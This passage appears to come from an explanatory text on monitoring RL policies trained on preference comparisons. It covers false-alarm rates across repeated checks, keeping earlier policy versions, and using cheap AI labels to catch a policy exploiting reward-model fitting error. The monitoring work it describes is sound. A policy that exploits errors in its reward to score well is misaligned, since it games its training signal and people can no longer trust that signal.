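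Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If a policy is not getting worse, ten independent checks have about a 22% chance of wrongly reporting a decline at least once. Dividing the 5% risk among the ten checks reduces this chance but requires about 70% more comparisons per check. The developer should also keep earlier versions of the policy, because a reliable test will usually detect the decline only after the policy's performance has peaked.

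AI labels can make part of this monitoring much cheaper. At Lambert's price of less than a cent per label, 3,920 AI comparisons cost under $40. They can show that a policy is exploiting fitting error, but detecting labeller error requires the human comparisons.
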